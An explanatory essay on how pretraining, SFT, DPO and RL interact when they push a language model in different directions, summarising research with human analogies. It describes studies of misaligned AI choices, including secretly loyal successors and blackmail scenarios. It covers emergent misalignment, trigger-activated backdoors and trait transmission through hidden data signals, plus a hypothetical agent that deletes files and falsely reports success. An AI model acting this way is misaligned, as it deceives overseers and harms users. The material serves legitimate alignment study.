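Unlike SFT, RL also learns from failures, by making low-scoring answers less likely. To find out which difference mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers changed the model less for the same improvement and preserved more of its earlier abilities. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

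In a small image task, the KL distance from the starting model accounted for 96% of the variation in how much models forgot. For language models the figure was 71%, partly because the measurements were noisier. The researchers do not know why a larger distance disrupts earlier knowledge and have not tested whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

RL's Razor implies that different training stages can prevail on different features of the same answer. In the example, RL reverses the model's preference between praise and criticism, but the earlier stages still determine the ratio of mild to lavish praise, because the reward treats both kinds of praise the same. Strong RL on one feature of an answer may leave many others unchanged.

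### The theory of elasticity

Ji and colleagues have a different reason to expect earlier training to persist, which is that pretraining uses far more data than later stages. They treat a language model as a program that compresses text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. Their theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, which stands for pretraining, a smaller one $D_2$, which stands for alignment, and a still smaller one $D_3$, which stands for some further fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. As $D_3$ grows, both get worse, and

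$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. The model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates faster than its fit to the pretraining data, and the ratio between the speeds is about the ratio between the sizes of the datasets. For base training and SFT in the models that Tice and colleagues trained, $k$ would be about 140. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end. When somebody pulls on the pair, the soft one stretches much further.

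The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas developers use them one after another. This matters a great deal. Suppose that pretraining text praises dull speeches 20% of the time and the alignment data praise them every time. In the theorem, the combined data have the average of the two rates, weighted by size. With $k = 140$, that average is

$$\frac{140 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 1}{141} \approx 0.206$$

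A model that matched this average would hardly have changed its behaviour during SFT. Real models change a lot, because the pretraining data are no longer present to outweigh the new examples, and because a model can distinguish a chat from a web page. Any influence the pretraining data still have during later fine-tuning must come through the weights, and the theorem does not describe how. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as the main limitation of their theory.

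Their experiments do train models in sequence. In one, they put base models through SFT and saved three snapshots along the way. They then trained an earlier snapshot on a later one's answers, and the later snapshot on the earlier one's answers, and compared the training losses. A lower loss means the model predicts its new training answers better. If models tend to return to an earlier state, the later snapshot should have the lower loss.

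| Model and SFT data | Loss going back | Loss going forward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.159 | 0.202 |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca, later snapshots | 0.227 | 0.323 |
| Llama2-13B, safety data | 0.242 | 0.244 |
| Llama2-7B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

Going back had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but some were almost ties. If the losses are averages per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.159 corresponds to a typical probability of about 85% for each correct token, and 0.202 to about 82%. The two directions also use different texts. If the earlier snapshot wrote more predictable answers, they would be easier to learn even without a pull towards pretraining. The results are consistent with elasticity, but they are weaker evidence for it than 27 matching comparisons suggest.

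### Rebound

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of dose more directly. They trained models towards a disposition, such as writing cheerful film reviews, with different numbers of examples, and then trained them in the opposite direction. Models given more examples scored higher at first but lost their advantage faster under the reverse training. The decline slowed as the models approached their original behaviour. This rebound towards the original behaviour was stronger in larger models, across three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion.

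These results suggest that more pretraining makes its effects harder to displace. More alignment training still helped, since models given more alignment examples behaved better until someone trained them the other way. Ji and colleagues did not follow the effect through a model's entire training because that would have cost too much.

Later work has complicated the picture. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that rebound works in both directions. Models that had learned bad behaviour from fine-tuning quickly lost most of it when they trained on ordinary good answers. A pull towards pretraining could explain this too, because the models had behaved fairly well at the outset. But the paper derives rebound from the model's current distribution of answers, and its formula makes no mention of pretraining. In the simplest case the force on the model's good behaviour is

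$$F = -\,q\sum_i g_i^2 + (1-q)\sum_i h_i^2$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model behaves well. The $g_i$ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens when it behaves well, and the $h_i$ are the same when it behaves badly. A sum of squares is large when one token dominates and small when many are possible.

Suppose the model behaves well 90% of the time. Its good answers always begin with the same token, and its bad answers begin with one of four equally likely tokens. The force is $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = -0.875$, a strong push away from good behaviour. If its good answers also begin with one of four equally likely tokens, the force is only $-0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = -0.2$. The researchers tested this with four sets of safety examples that ranged from a single template to many styles. Models trained on the less varied sets did lose their good behaviour faster,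 even when the later training was unrelated to safety. The effect of safety training therefore depends on how varied the examples are, as well as how many there are.

The paper also reports a trace of earlier fine-tuning that ordinary tests would miss. The researchers trained models towards a disposition for varying lengths of time, reversed the training until each model scored about the same as it had originally, and then repeated the first training. Models that had first been trained for longer relearned the disposition faster. Elasticity as Ji and colleagues describe it does not explain this, because models that had returned to their pretraining behaviour should no longer differ. All of these experiments used SFT on limited data, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to RL or to commercial models.

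Even harmless examples differ in how much alignment they undo. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) chose several subsets of 3,000 examples from 15,000 ordinary instructions. One subset contained the examples that called for the largest changes to the model's weights, and another contained examples that called for average changes. The researchers then measured how far a Qwen model's answers were from those of its pretrained and aligned versions. The large-change examples left the model closer to its pretrained version than the average ones did (0.14 versus 0.18) and farther from its aligned version (0.25 versus 0.17). A Llama model showed the same pattern. The researchers also looked for evidence that the large-change examples pushed the weights directly back along the path that alignment had taken, but found only modest correlations.

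### Reward models that inherit values

When the reward in RL comes from a reward model, it is not entirely separate from the earlier stages of training, because developers usually build reward models from language models. The formula for RL doesn't show this, since the earlier stages appear in it only in the starting odds. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

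They grouped some of these words under two headings from psychology. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". The reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged about four and two.

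Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings to test whether preference data could remove the difference between them. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Runs with more pairs ended with smaller gaps, and the gap between Llama and Gemma was small after about 100,000 pairs. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text and may also have preserved its values.

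So no single number of pairs is enough to override what a model learned before preference training. The results are also weaker evidence about pretraining than the paper's title suggests. The runs began from instruction-tuned models, so the surviving differences might come partly from the companies' earlier SFT or RL. But the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, which makes pretraining a plausible source. Training reward models directly from these pretrained versions would be a better test.

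A bias inherited by the reward model gives the earlier stages a second way to influence RL. Suppose a model gives frank answers 10% of the time, and the human judgments alone would justify a weighted reward difference of 3 in favour of frankness. RL would then raise frank answers to about 69%. If the reward model inherited some bias against frankness and the difference is only 2, they would rise to about 45%. A test of the finished chatbot would make RL look weak, although part of the cause is the reward model's bias.

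The false instruction in Doll's experiment had a similar effect on people, changing how much each win and loss counted. In both cases, an earlier influence alters the signal that was supposed to correct it.

### Preference pairs that agree in values

A large number of preference pairs may also contain almost no signal about the disposition in question. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had another model judge whether each answer supported a given position on the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

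SFT changed these stances quickly. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration. The shift was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions, became 15 points more likely to give supportive answers but hardly more likely to give neutral ones. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not set out to teach them opinions.

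Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation with two popular datasets and three methods: DPO, its variant SimPO, and PPO, which is RL with a reward model and a KL penalty. They conclude that preference optimisation changed the models' values little or not at all, but their figures include exceptions. With one of the datasets, SimPO made answers about climate change 27 points more supportive and PPO made them 20 points more so, compared with 38 points from SFT. On immigration and abortion, most of the changes were smaller.

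The changes were probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly expressed the same values and differed in tone, length or style. The reward difference between two stances in the formula is then about zero, so multiplying it by any $b$ leaves the log-odds almost unchanged, however many pairs the developers collect.

To check this explanation, the researchers generated two answers to each of 9,453 questions, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and always marked the same side as better. The methods now gave very different results. On immigration, when the data favoured support, DPO raised supportive answers by 53 points and SimPO raised them by 15. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO barely changed the model in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to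 the KL penalty, and lowering the penalty weight did allow larger changes.

Preference optimisation therefore seems to change a model's values much only when the preferred and rejected answers differ strongly in values, and even then it does not always do so. The study also does not cover pretraining. It shows that SFT can set a stance that later training with weak signals leaves in place, but it does not show that such a stance would survive strong RL.

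The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, which compared the public versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pretraining. The two kinds behaved much alike in ethical dilemmas, in their responses to harmful requests and in how often they cheated on programming tasks. One would expect this similarity if RL had mostly rewarded other things, such as correct answers in mathematics, so it does not show that SFT resists RL where the two conflict. The researchers declined to extend the finding to other model families and thought it might change in future versions of Gemini.

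### Why a count of examples can mislead

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that when SFT causes an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that display it often works poorly. The researchers studied traits including negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a test scenario. A model can apparently pick up a trait from data in which filters find no examples of it.

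The same amount of fine-tuning can have different effects on models that were pretrained differently. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes models that went through different pretraining curricula, or ways of arranging the training data, and then through the same fine-tuning on good examples. Bad answers nearly disappeared from the ordinary output of both kinds of model, but one kind was still more likely to produce them when given prompts designed to bring them out.

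The dose of training can be defined in at least three ways: by the input, such as the number of examples; by the signal relevant to the conflict, such as the reward difference between praise and criticism; or by the resulting change in the model's log-odds. Only the change in log-odds can be compared directly between stages, because it means the same thing whether it came from two billion tokens or two thousand. But it measures the outcome, so predicting the outcome also requires knowing how much a given input changes the log-odds.

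### Whether human conflicts have a measurable dose

Human influences could go on the same scale of outcomes. The model of choice that Guitart-Masip and colleagues used has almost the same form as the formula for RL. If people choose according to the usual logistic rule, their log-odds of pressing the button are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{press})}{P(\text{wait})} = \left(g + \pi V\right) + \left(Q(\text{press}) - Q(\text{wait})\right)$$

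The first bracket is the bias that participants brought to the task or that the promise of a win triggered, and the second is what they learned from reward. For the participant in the earlier example, who had to wait in order to win, the bias of 0.5 cancelled the learned difference of −0.5.

However, raising the reward affects her less than it affects a language model, because it strengthens both her learned preference and the bias opposing it. Suppose the prize doubles, so that all her learned values double and $V$ rises from 0.6 to 1.2. The learned difference is now −1, but the bias has grown to 0.8, so she still presses 45% of the time. If the bias had stayed at 0.5, as the starting log-odds do in RL, she would have pressed 38% of the time.

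Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to a measured dose is the age at which Taiwanese girls joined their future husbands' families. Wolf's birth rates were 185 per 1,000 years of marriage for the earliest arrivals and 265 for the latest. If these rates are treated as yearly chances of a birth, nine or ten more years of childhood together are associated with log-odds about 0.46 lower. The conversion is rough because births also depend on health and on how long the marriage lasts, and the trauma of adoption could also explain the difference. The rates do show that the strength of the effect varied with the amount of exposure, and few of the other cases offer such evidence.

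For the kibbutz marriages, even the size of the effect depends on a disputed baseline. About 0.5% of Shepher's couples came from the same childhood group. If 5% would have done so without aversion or social pressure, the shift is about −2.3 in log-odds. If the expected share was 0.5%, which is closer to Hartung's conclusion, there was no shift. Researchers can measure a language model's starting probability by asking it the same question a thousand times before training, but they have no equivalent way to measure the baseline for a kibbutz.

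Human inputs are even harder to compare with a model's. If a mother tells her son twice a week for fifteen years to leave the last slice of cake, he hears it about 1,560 times. That is far fewer than 100,000 preference pairs, but his training wasn't necessarily weaker. He can see her face, he knows she will be there tomorrow, and one embarrassing dinner may teach him more than a hundred reminders. There is no rate for converting reminders into preference pairs, and any such rate would probably differ from one disposition to another.

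An experiment could estimate such a rate for a narrow task. Researchers could vary how often participants hear a false instruction and how much money the correct choice earns, then work out how many repetitions offset one extra dollar. The same design would work with SFT examples and RL rewards in a model. But the result would hold only for that instruction and those sums, and would not measure the strength of a lifelong drive or a custom that a whole village enforces. In serious human conflicts, we usually know which influence prevailed but not how strong each one was.

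## Experiments that set training stages against one another

Researchers can control the influences on a language model more closely than those on a person. In 2026, several groups used this control to study dispositions such as behaving well as an AI, refusing harmful requests and favouring one side of a political question.

### Documents about good and bad AIs

Tice and colleagues asked whether models behave badly partly because their training text describes AIs that behave badly. They trained four main versions of their model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most documents that mention AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of computer-generated documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI always chose well in one version's documents and always chose badly in the other's.

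The researchers also trained versions that saw such documents only in a short phase at the end of base training. All versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action when given two options. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

| AI documents in base training | Base model | After post-training, told it is an AI assistant | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
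|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74% | 48% | 43% |

The researchers had generated documents about the situations in these questions, but none for another 1,503 questions, which they drew from textbooks. On the textbook questions, documents about good AIs throughout base training still lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6%, and the rate after post-training with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt from 31% to 7%. The effect therefore carried over to new situations, although the question format stayed the same.

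The gap between 34% and 9% shows that pretraining can have a lasting effect, but not that it prevailed in a conflict, because the documents about good AIs and the post-training both favoured good behaviour. Only the documents about bad AIs conflicted with post-training, and the results were strange. The version that saw them throughout base training ended at 21% misalignment, well below the version that never saw them. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it later. But this version's misalignment had already fallen early in midtraining, while the share of bad examples was unchanged, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that. When the bad examples came only at the end, they did leave the finished model worse than the ordinary one.

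Late documents moved the base models most, but much of that effect disappeared in post-training. Good examples throughout base training put the base model 2.1 log-odds units below the ordinary one, and the gap was still 1.6 after post-training, with the AI assistant prompt. Good examples at the end produced a gap of 4.5, which shrank to 1.4. Bad examples at the end produced a gap of 1.2 in the other direction, which shrank to 0.3. The conversions to log-odds are rough because they use averages over many questions, and the prompts for base and post-trained models differed slightly. The early documents also came in about ten times the quantity, so their effect may have lasted because of amount as well as timing.

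On a personality questionnaire covering traits such as narcissism, post-training removed most of the differences the documents had made between the versions. But the differences on the misalignment questions also survived further training on 1.9 million conversations about coding and multiple-choice problems. The researchers had expected the models to move back towards the base models' behaviour, based on the theory of elasticity, but they did not.

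The post-training in this study was fairly weak, since it included no RL and its safety examples mainly concerned toxic or dangerous requests. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. They also tested OLMo 2, a published model of similar size that had not seen their documents. It chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The rest of its pretraining text also differed, but its score shows that a model can reach a low rate without specially added stories about good AIs.

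### When to introduce safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied timing more systematically. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with web text that a filter had rated safe. They added harmful material that another model had rewritten to explain why it was harmful, along with examples of refusals. Depending on the model, they introduced these additions at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never.

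Under ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model that had seen only safe text was the least safe. This broadly held after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after another round of fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. The model that started at 20% then kept its safe behaviour best.

The ranking changed with a different method of producing answers. In some versions, the researchers had marked harmful text with a special tag. The model could then write ten candidate continuations at a time and discard the half it predicted were most likely to lead to the tag. With this method, the safest model was the one that had seen the tags from the start, possibly because it had more training in predicting them. Early tagging also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from harmful text in the model's internal activity,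 even after instruction tuning.

An earlier start also means more safety text in total. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter in itself, because more safety text did not consistently make a model safer. But a moderate amount might work better than a large one regardless of timing. To separate the effects of timing and amount, they would have to give every model the same amount of safety text and vary only when it appears in training.

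*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that timing effects in models might resemble critical periods in vision, when early experience shapes sight most strongly. Tice and colleagues found that documents at the end of pretraining had the largest effect on base models, which counts against a critical period for good behaviour early in pretraining. However, the effect of early exposure lasted better.

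Text seen late in pretraining may also change how a model responds to the training that follows. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tests whether the text at the very end of pretraining affects how much ordinary DPO or RL weakens refusals learned in SFT, and finds that it does. Two models that look alike when post-training begins may therefore diverge during it, so testing the base model can miss some effects of pretraining.

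### Opinions along five post-training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, set post-training stages against each other. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as US Democrats and Republicans, and built training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the answers came from one side. They then trained three base models in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO is a form of RL in which the model gives several answers to the same question and learns from the ones that score above the average for that question.

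When a moderate majority of the training data favoured one side of a question, the model usually leaned further towards that side than the data did. This exaggeration was smallest in training paths that ended in GRPO. On questions outside the training set, the models leaned the same way but less strongly.

To see whether a later stage could remove an existing preference, Liu and colleagues used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 different political leanings. The copies ranged from never siding with the Democratic majority to siding with it 99% of the time. They then trained each copy further on every mixture of opinions. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set could neutralise any starting preference. After DPO on a balanced set, the models stayed close to where they had started, and extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become neutral. On some training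 paths with GRPO, no mixture restored balance in the models with the strongest preferences.

A calculation for a single question shows why SFT and DPO differ so much. Let $q$ be the share of the new training data that favours the Democratic answer, $p_0$ the model's probability of giving it beforehand and $p$ the probability afterwards. If training runs to completion, the results are

$$\text{SFT:}\quad p = q$$

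$$\text{DPO:}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + b\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $b$ is one divided by the penalty weight, as in the formula for RL. The starting probability does not appear in the SFT result, so balanced data lead to a balanced model from any starting point. In DPO, balanced data make the last term zero, and the model keeps its old preference exactly. A model that favours the Democratic answer 90% of the time has log-odds of about 2.2. With $b = 2$, it becomes neutral only if three quarters of the new pairs favour the Republican answer. From 99%, about nine pairs in ten must do so.

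GRPO has an additional problem. Its training signal for each answer depends on

$$r_i - \bar r$$

the difference between that answer's score and the average score of its group. If all the answers in a group are the same, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When a model gives the Democratic answer 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups of eight answers are unanimous. At 99%, about 92% are. Liu and colleagues offer this lack of variety as a possible reason why GRPO exaggerates majorities less, and it could also explain why GRPO struggles to remove a strong preference.

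These results count against any rule that ranks training stages by their order alone. SFT and DPO followed the same first stage and used the same mixtures of opinions, yet one erased the earlier preference and the other preserved it.

### What remains of an earlier opinion

Two models with the same political leaning can differ in how easily they lose it. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of pushing models towards the opposing side and counted how many answers flipped. The table shows the results for models that leaned Democratic at the end of training.

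| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt telling the model to switch sides | Shrinking the last stage's weight changes | Further fine-tuning, two-stage paths | Further fine-tuning, three-stage paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% | 28% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% | 83% |

The models that had once leaned Republican were the hardest to move with a prompt, but many of their answers flipped back when the researchers shrank the weight changes from the last stage. Shrinking those changes partly undoes the stage that had reversed the opinion, so some flipping back is expected. Further fine-tuning is a better test of whether the old preference remains. On the three-stage paths, models that had once leaned Republican flipped twice as often as those that had started neutral, which suggests that later training had suppressed the old preference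 without removing it. On the two-stage paths the difference was small, and it vanished for models that had moved from Democratic to Republican. The stability tests covered only one model and one kind of political question.

Later training can also damage abilities that it does not target. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. With SFT, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. At first they could still answer from the other side when asked to. With more training they failed more often, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer expressed the other view. DPO and RL with a learned reward had similar effects.

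People usually keep the ability to say what someone with different preferences would choose. A guest who never takes the last slice of cake can still say what a greedier guest would do. Dierking and colleagues restored much of this ability in the models by training them only on questions about which answer matches which view, and this mostly didn't change which answers the models favoured. However, the extra training taught something close to the lost ability, so its success doesn't prove that the ability had only been suppressed.

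### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of late training can have effects far outside its subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, claiming, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

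The broad misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for teaching purposes for instance, even though the code was the same. The persona selection model, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* attributes to Marks and colleagues, would explain this. According to this theory, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Secretly adding security flaws fits a malicious character, whereas a helpful teacher might supply them on request. If the theory is right, neither stage produced the misalignment alone, because the late training drew on a character learned in pretraining.

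The late training did not erase all the effects of earlier training. Most of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were still acceptable, and the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Misalignment was more common when the question resembled the training data, such as when the model had to answer in code. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so ordinary tests would have missed the misbehavior.

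Post-training is not necessary for the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version. They advise caution about the size of the difference because, in this test, they sometimes couldn't tell whether an answer was insecure code or a sign of broader misalignment.

Good examples in pretraining do not seem to offer much protection against later fine-tuning on harmful advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the version that had learned from documents about good AIs. That version had kept its good behaviour through much more harmless training, so the content of the later data mattered more than its quantity. According to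 Tice and colleagues, work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025 found emergent misalignment in realistic post-training too, so the effect is not limited to artificial fine-tuning.

Pretraining can still influence how far such damage spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an artificial world in which every task has a right and a wrong kind of answer. The researchers varied the share of wrong answers in pretraining, trained all the models to give right ones, and then taught them to answer a single task wrongly. As the share of wrong answers in pretraining rose, the spread to other tasks grew from about 20% to about 37% of the change on the trained task. Alignment training had hidden this difference until the models were taught to answer wrongly. The researchers used an artificial world because the same experiment in natural language would require pretraining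 many large models.

Traces of earlier stages may also help predict where a model will fail. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models reading test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From this activity, they could predict how well aligned the models' answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning. This may be because earlier dispositions survive, or because some questions are easier to answer badly.

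### Human-like behaviour after post-training

Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict people's systematic mistakes. For example, many people expect tails after a coin has landed heads five times in a row. Training for correct answers penalises this mistake, so the two stages conflict.

Binz, Akata and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on records of behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants (*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, 2026). They gave each model the transcript of an experiment and measured how much probability it assigned to what the participant did next. The base model predicted participants' behaviour better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The gap was largest in tasks about reasoning and language.

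The average losses were small, however, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, so post-training left most of the human-like behaviour in place. Across successive generations of Qwen models, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16, while the base models became better at predicting people. Post-trained models also tend to give less varied answers, but Binz and colleagues concluded that this alone could not explain the loss.

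Later training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on data from earlier psychology experiments, became better at predicting people's behavior even in new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. So whether later training made a model more or less human-like depended on what it rewarded or taught the model to imitate.

### Why incidents cannot identify the responsible stage

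An AI agent working for a company might delete a customer's files and then claim that the job went well. As with the blackmail results, one could blame either RL, for rewarding finished tasks, or pretraining, for its stories about deceptive machines. The incident supports one explanation over the other only to the extent that it was more likely under that explanation:

$$\frac{P(\text{RL} \mid \text{incident})}{P(\text{pretraining} \mid \text{incident})} = \frac{P(\text{RL})}{P(\text{pretraining})} \times \frac{P(\text{incident} \mid \text{RL})}{P(\text{incident} \mid \text{pretraining})}$$

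If such an incident would occur in 3 of 1,000 jobs under the first explanation and in 2 of 1,000 under the second, an observer who began undecided should now favour RL by only three to two. This also assumes that exactly one stage was responsible, but both may have contributed, or the cause could be the instructions and tools the company gave the agent.

Liu and colleagues point out that a single sequence of training cannot separate the effect of one stage from what the model retained from earlier ones. They needed five sequences to do so, and a deployed model has gone through only one. Its developer could test saved copies from before and after each stage, but outsiders rarely have access to them, and even the developer may struggle to give every copy the same test. For example, the base model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned answered every question with code, so they had to rewrite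 their questions as parts of a web application. Similarly, a base model that cannot operate an agent's tools would not delete the files, but this would not show that pretraining played no part in the deletion.

The cause may even lie in another model's training. Liu and colleagues had models with strong opinions answer 5,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards the same opinions, although the data contained no opinion questions. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* similarly reports that training on number sequences from a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Someone who inspected the second model's SFT data would find only numbers and might wrongly blame pretraining or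 RL.

### Scores on the five measures

The table scores the experiments in which one stage opposed another. It leaves out the results on the lasting benefit of documents about good AIs and on the order of safety data within pretraining, because neither involves a clear conflict between stages.

| Measure | Main evidence | What prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained situation | A second SFT neutralises any political leaning, but DPO on balanced data leaves it almost unchanged | The later stage with SFT, often the earlier one with DPO or GRPO |
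| New situations | Insecure code leads to misaligned answers on 20% of unrelated questions, while most answers and refusals survive | Neither completely |
| Persistence | Part of the effect of late documents about bad AIs survives post-training, but the effect of early ones does not | Mixed |
| Residue | Some reversed opinions return more easily than they appear in models that started neutral | The later stage, with a trace of the earlier one |
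| Internal representation | Activity before narrow fine-tuning helps to predict where misalignment appears afterwards | Not settled |

No training stage prevails in every situation. The later stage has an advantage in the situations it covers, especially when it trains the model to imitate specific answers. Human norms similarly prevail where other people are watching, but a finished model has no such observers, so the cause must be different.

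The experiments also don't settle the case that matters most to developers of current models, in which RL strongly rewards the opposite of a disposition learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues used no RL. Liu and colleagues used RL, but against preferences that came from SFT, and their models had at most eight billion parameters. Binz and colleagues tested models trained to reason, but the developers of those models had also changed much else between the base model and the finished one. Predicting the outcome in that case would require at least the starting odds and the reward difference, because in these experiments knowing the stage was not enough to predict the result.

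## What evidence would confirm or refute the analogy

If a model returns to an old habit, as people often do, the cause may be different, and a theory that ignored people might have predicted the same result. A test of the analogy has to establish which similarities between people and models affect the outcome, and where the analogy's predictions differ from those of a simpler theory.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

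An argument by analogy uses something we know fairly well, the source, to draw a conclusion about something else, the target. Here the source is people and the target is language models. Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do.

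The philosopher Mary Hesse accepted an analogy only if the shared features were causally linked, in the source, to the feature we want to predict. She also rejected an analogy if the target lacked something essential to that link. Physicists once treated heat as a kind of fluid, for example, but a fluid is conserved as it flows and heat is not. Both conditions are a little too strict, according to the encyclopedia. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with the electricity in his laboratory. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction to points.

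Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has a more flexible version. It requires a clear connection in the source (human conflicts) between the known similarities and the predicted feature, and no known difference that would break this connection in the target (AI training). Which similarities and differences matter depends on the prediction. For example, the fact that pretraining and evolution both come first matters only if coming first helped decide the human outcomes.

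The causes suggested by the human cases do not meet these conditions well. Enforcement and innate drives matter in humans because they keep acting, and a finished model has no counterpart to either unless something in the prompt takes its place. No known difference between humans and models rules out reinterpretation in models, but the evidence that reinterpretation caused people to like chili is weak.

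Even a good analogy is mainly useful for deciding what to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it is hard to treat an analogy as confirmation. We usually know the similarities before we make the argument, so listing them adds no new evidence. The similarities can influence the probability we start with, but after that we need new observations.

### The extrapolator's circle

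Scientists apply findings from one population (the source) to another (the target) because they cannot study the target well enough directly. To trust the result, they need to know that the target works like the source in the respects that matter. But if they knew that much about the target, they might not need the source. The philosopher Daniel Steel described this problem, and Trott, who researches language models, explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book.

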